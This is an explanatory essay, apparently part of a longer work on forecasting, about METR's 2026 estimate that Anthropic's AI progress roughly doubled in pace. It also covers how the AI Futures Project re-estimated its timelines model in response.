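In November 2026 the AI Futures Project had to deal with a surprise of about this size from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training computation, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though it had free use of Anthropic's models.

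The main published measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmark results into one score. METR compared AECI's growth since October 2025 with its growth before then.

| Basis | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% range 1.5–2.8) |
| AECI, other reasonable analysis choices | 1.1–2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
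| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 unsurprising |

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier models may have scored too low on the index, which would exaggerate the company's acceleration, or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. The overall judgement covers only well-specified tasks.

METR guessed that AI was causing perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but called this substantially uncertain. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the change. It also notes that METR lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

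Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative for its conclusions. Anthropic's stated reason was that confidential details might help its competitors move faster. METR added that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. A forecaster who uses the estimate of two is therefore relying more on METR's judgement than on the published index.

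To compare the finding with its own model, the AI Futures Project needed to know how much of the acceleration AI had caused. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, AI alone speeds up progress by a factor of 1.8. If the split is by ratio instead, AI accounts for a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.74, and everything else for about 1.15. Lifland and colleagues put the AI-caused speed-up at 1.7. Their most aggressive forecast, made less than three months earlier with Kokotajlo's parameters, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up at least that large by November.

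The size of the surprise depends on where the true figure falls in METR's range. If progress is only 1.3 times as fast as before, the same split by ratio gives an AI-caused speed-up of about 1.2, which would have surprised few people. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 that year.

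### Checking the measurement

A rise in an index can come from faster progress or from a single jump, and the two lead to very different forecasts. Suppose a milestone is 60 index points away and progress has been 15 points a year, so the wait is four years. A one-off jump of 5 points shortens the wait by four months, while progress 1.9 times as fast shortens it by almost two years.

Mowshowitz acknowledges that Anthropic's public models alone could support a jump that came with the company's larger Mythos models. The unreleased models in METR's data continue the steeper trend, and adding them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump followed by a pace 1.63 times the old one fitted the points quite well. In the example above, that combination gives a wait of about two years and three months, close to the two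 years and one month without a jump. The public data therefore don't settle the exact shape of the trend, but a jump with no acceleration fits them poorly.

The timing may also reflect Anthropic benefiting from reasoning training later than OpenAI did. In the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, begun in 2024, nostalgebraist pointed out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. Anthropic's progress did not speed up by a similar amount until late 2025. If AI assistance had caused a further acceleration, one might expect some company to have sped up twice. This argument is consistent with METR's index, but it casts doubt on the 80%, for which the evidence is largely redacted.

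Later that month, OpenAI published a second measurement, the *pretraining loss* of 13 models. This measures how poorly a model predicts unseen text, here taken from OpenAI's own code, before reinforcement learning begins. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the results. In their fit, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

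This looks like strong support for an acceleration, but other measures are hard to square with it. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), the factor ranges from about four to ten depending on how the lines are fitted, and neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's own capability index shows a break at that time. Researchers at METR suggested that models also differ in how well they use longer answers, which can raise benchmark scores with little change in loss. The loss of Anthropic's models also seemed to fall faster in 2026, but less clearly. Kaplan (2026) stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend at all on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, which teaches models to write code and solve science problems.

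The break could also be a one-off. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary research at once. Catching up this way would produce a steep fall in loss without any help from AI. METR's loss analysis therefore makes it more likely that something sped up in 2026, but provides little evidence about the cause or how long the speedup will last.

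### What a doubled pace implies about researchers

A measured pace usually has to be put through separate equations before it can change a forecast. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, used the figure of two in a three-step calculation to estimate how much AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers.

First, if training runs keep growing at their old rate, better software has to provide all of the extra growth in effective compute. With *s* as the share of past growth that came from software,

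required speed-up of software = 1 + 1/s

This gives 3 if software provided half of past growth and 2.5 if it provided two-thirds. Cotra estimated 2.5 to 3, then widened the range to 2 to 3 because the total acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

Second, better software requires labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumed that the two matter about equally, so software progress is proportional to the square root of each. If computing power stays on its old trend, labour has to rise by the square of the software speed-up, a factor of 4 to 9.

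Third, faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner. The human workforce is still growing at about its old rate, so AI has to provide more and more help to maintain the new pace. Cotra estimated that the necessary labour uplift would reach about 10 after several months, but called the figure very uncertain.

The second step depends heavily on the assumed exponent for labour. To speed up software by a factor of 2.5, labour would need the following uplift:

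| Exponent on labour | Required labour uplift |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3.7 |
| 0.5 (Cotra's assumption) | 6.3 |
| 0.3 | 21 |

Every row uses the same observation. Someone who enters "a tenfold labour uplift" into a timelines model as if it were data also brings in Cotra's structure, and should count part of any resulting revision as structural.

The main outside check on the figure of 10 is weak. It comes from informal polls in which Anthropic's staff used emoji reactions to report how much the latest model sped up their work. By October the reported figure was 12, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier staff survey for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and cited research showing that people estimate such speed-ups poorly.

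Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, first endorsed a similar calculation and then argued against it. METR had ruled out faster growth in training computation, but not in the computing power used for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more chips. In Greenblatt's model, doubling experimental computing power relative to its trend would by itself make overall progress 1.24 times as fast. Cotra's simpler equations give a factor between 1.21 and 1.28. With that doubling, the labour uplift required for a 2.5-fold software speed-up would fall from 6.3 to 3.1.

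This also makes METR's 80% harder to interpret. If AI made researchers more productive and the company bought more chips as a result, the extra progress depended on both. As in the four-run method, the share attributed to AI depends partly on which change comes first.

Tadepalli's other argument is that a large uplift has implausible consequences. If AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its computing power for experiments, to giving up its best models. OpenAI had asked its researchers a similar question, and the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's staff or 30% of its computing power to keep the latest models instead of going back to GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies an uplift of only about 1.3, and an overall acceleration of 1.10 to 1.12.

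That figure is probably too low for Anthropic. The question was put to another company's staff, and it compared the latest models with an older one, so the answers leave out the help the older model already gave. Tadepalli also expects the true figure to be higher. Still, asking people what they would give up measures uplift better than asking them for a multiple, because they have to consider what they would lose.

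### Re-estimating with the simulations that match

Lifland and colleagues responded first with their existing equations. They kept only the simulations in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026 and discarded the others. This is Bayes' rule inside a fixed model, and it re-estimates all the parameters at once. They also made several simpler extrapolations of the date of the Superhuman AI Researcher:

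| Method | Forecast date |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, matching simulations only | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extension of AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in software research uplift per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in how far Anthropic has automated its research tasks | late 2027 |
| Trend in labour uplift reported by staff | mid-2028 |

Kokotajlo's earlier median for this milestone was around the end of 2028, and the group's other forecasts were later. The filtered model therefore moved the date at least 22 months earlier with no change to its equations. This run applied the old model to the new data, a comparison that was missing in December 2025, and it shows that the November revision was mainly a data revision. However, the 1.7 figure was itself a product of METR's analysis and the group's own arithmetic.

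The filtered date is less reliable than the size of the shift suggests, because it depends on runs that were rare in the model. Suppose a forecaster has 10,000 simulations and 400 of them match. In 300 of those, progress is fast because AI already has good research taste, and the milestone arrives in early 2027. In the other 100, progress is fast because AI is unusually helpful with coding, and the milestone arrives in 2028. The median of the matching runs is then in early 2027. If the split were reversed, it would be in 2028. The original forecast would have been nearly the same either way, because these runs were only 4% of the total, so the modellers would have had little reason to check the split before November.

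Filtering the simulations also cannot produce an explanation that is missing from all of them, just as the household could not work out its heat pump's efficiency curve from its meter readings.

Forecasters can test the surviving runs against other evidence. In the typical surviving run, AI's research taste already matched the median researcher's in September 2026, which is partly why the filtered date is so early. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues evaluated public models on tasks relevant to AI research, including designing new AI evaluations (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). METR's staff did not consider any of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). This is some evidence against the runs with good research taste, though Anthropic's unreleased models may do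 better, and designing evaluations is only one kind of research.

Requiring the simulations to match a second data point also helps. When Lifland and colleagues required them to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May as well as 1.7 in November, the forecast became later, because the typical run that matched only the November figure had been accelerating more sharply than a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 over those months.

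The simpler methods do not depend on rare runs, but each makes structural assumptions of its own. Most leave out the further acceleration that automation would bring, so their dates are too late if that feedback is strong. The staff reports may be too optimistic, which would make that method's dates too early. Nearly all the methods also use data from Anthropic, so their rough agreement on dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028 is weaker evidence than agreement among four independent methods would be. Lifland and colleagues used their judgement to combine the results. They thought the Superhuman AI Researcher was likely to arrive in 2027, and gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

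### Looking for a fault in the structure

The group then looked for reasons its model had given the speed-up such a low chance. It considered different parameter values and changes to the equations, but called the analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusion. One of its leading candidates concerned AIs close to the Automated Coder level. The group also inferred that recent points on Epoch AI's index had each multiplied AI's uplift by more than earlier points had. A model that assumes a constant factor per point would be accurate for years and then predict too little uplift just as AI became useful for research.

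Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop into three stages: more capable AI provides more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. Davidson thinks the first stage has turned out much stronger than expected, while the second has changed less. Davidson argues that a doubled pace rules out the strictest views on experiment bottlenecks, but that chips could still become a constraint later. The third stage may also be somewhat stronger, because part of the recent acceleration came from progress being easier than expected, for example through reinforcement learning.

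Davidson adds that anyone who accepts that progress has sped up has to revise at least one stage upwards. In the AI Futures Model, a stronger first or second stage means a larger *m*, and a stronger third stage means a smaller β. Either change lowers *b* and makes a fast takeoff more likely. The exception is Tadepalli's explanation, that Anthropic simply used more chips for experiments than its earlier trend implied. In that case, progress could speed up with all three stages unchanged.

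The evidence also doesn't cover the later part of takeoff. As Tadepalli points out, METR studied the automation of AI research, but many people who expect slow progress think the obstacle comes afterwards, for instance in collecting data for other kinds of work. METR's finding should hardly change their view of that step.

### Rebuilding too early and too late

A group that rebuilds too readily risks building a temporary event into its equations. The one-off explanations for the trends at Anthropic and OpenAI could still prove right, and a model rebuilt around permanent acceleration would then need rebuilding again. Each rebuild also discards part of the track record readers can use to judge the model. IHME replaced its hybrid model after little more than three weeks, so hardly anyone could test its longer-range forecasts.

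Waiting to revise a forecast can also prolong its errors. The OBR's productivity forecasts were too high for years before its large downgrades. Mowshowitz thinks that many people who were shocked by METR's finding had made a similar mistake, because Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in a document published six weeks earlier. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Mowshowitz suspects that many of the November revisions were people "fixing their failure to update previously", but also worries that some went too far. Tadepalli calls the reactions "suspiciously asymmetric". A list of surprises written in advance should therefore include some that would move the forecast later, such as Google's models catching up with its rivals', which Tadepalli counts as evidence that AI assistance does not yet determine who leads.

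A third option is to stop publishing, as the New York Fed did with its natural-rate estimates during the pandemic. This avoids false precision but is of little use to people who must make decisions in the meantime.

Changing the weights on existing models is much quicker than rebuilding one, and it gives part of the benefit. Suppose the main model in the trigger example gives a milestone a 30% chance by the end of 2027 and the rival gives it 70%. The combined forecast starts at 38%. It rises to 56% if the forecaster is certain the surprising event happened, and to 45% if the forecaster has only the fallible report. (Each model's own figure would also change, but this example leaves that out.) The forecaster can publish the new number the same day and spend the following months rebuilding the equations.

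A rebuild is justified once the measurement has been checked and holds up, no plausible parameter values fit both the surprise and the earlier data, and there is an argument for the new equations that does not depend on the surprise. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project met the first condition only in part, because so much of METR's evidence was hidden. The project's filtered simulations showed that the old equations could produce the observed speed-up, though perhaps only if AI had better research taste than it actually did. The project had candidates for new equations but had not settled on one. It was therefore reasonable to re-estimate the model, publish simpler extrapolations beside it and postpone a rebuild.

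Evidence from Anthropic could settle the matter fairly quickly. The company knows how fast its computing power for experiments has grown, and it could ask its staff how many colleagues or chips they would give up to keep its latest models. If computing power stayed on trend and staff would give up many colleagues or chips, the August model probably understated how much AI helps with research. If computing power grew much faster than before, the modellers should first update that projection and re-run the old equations.
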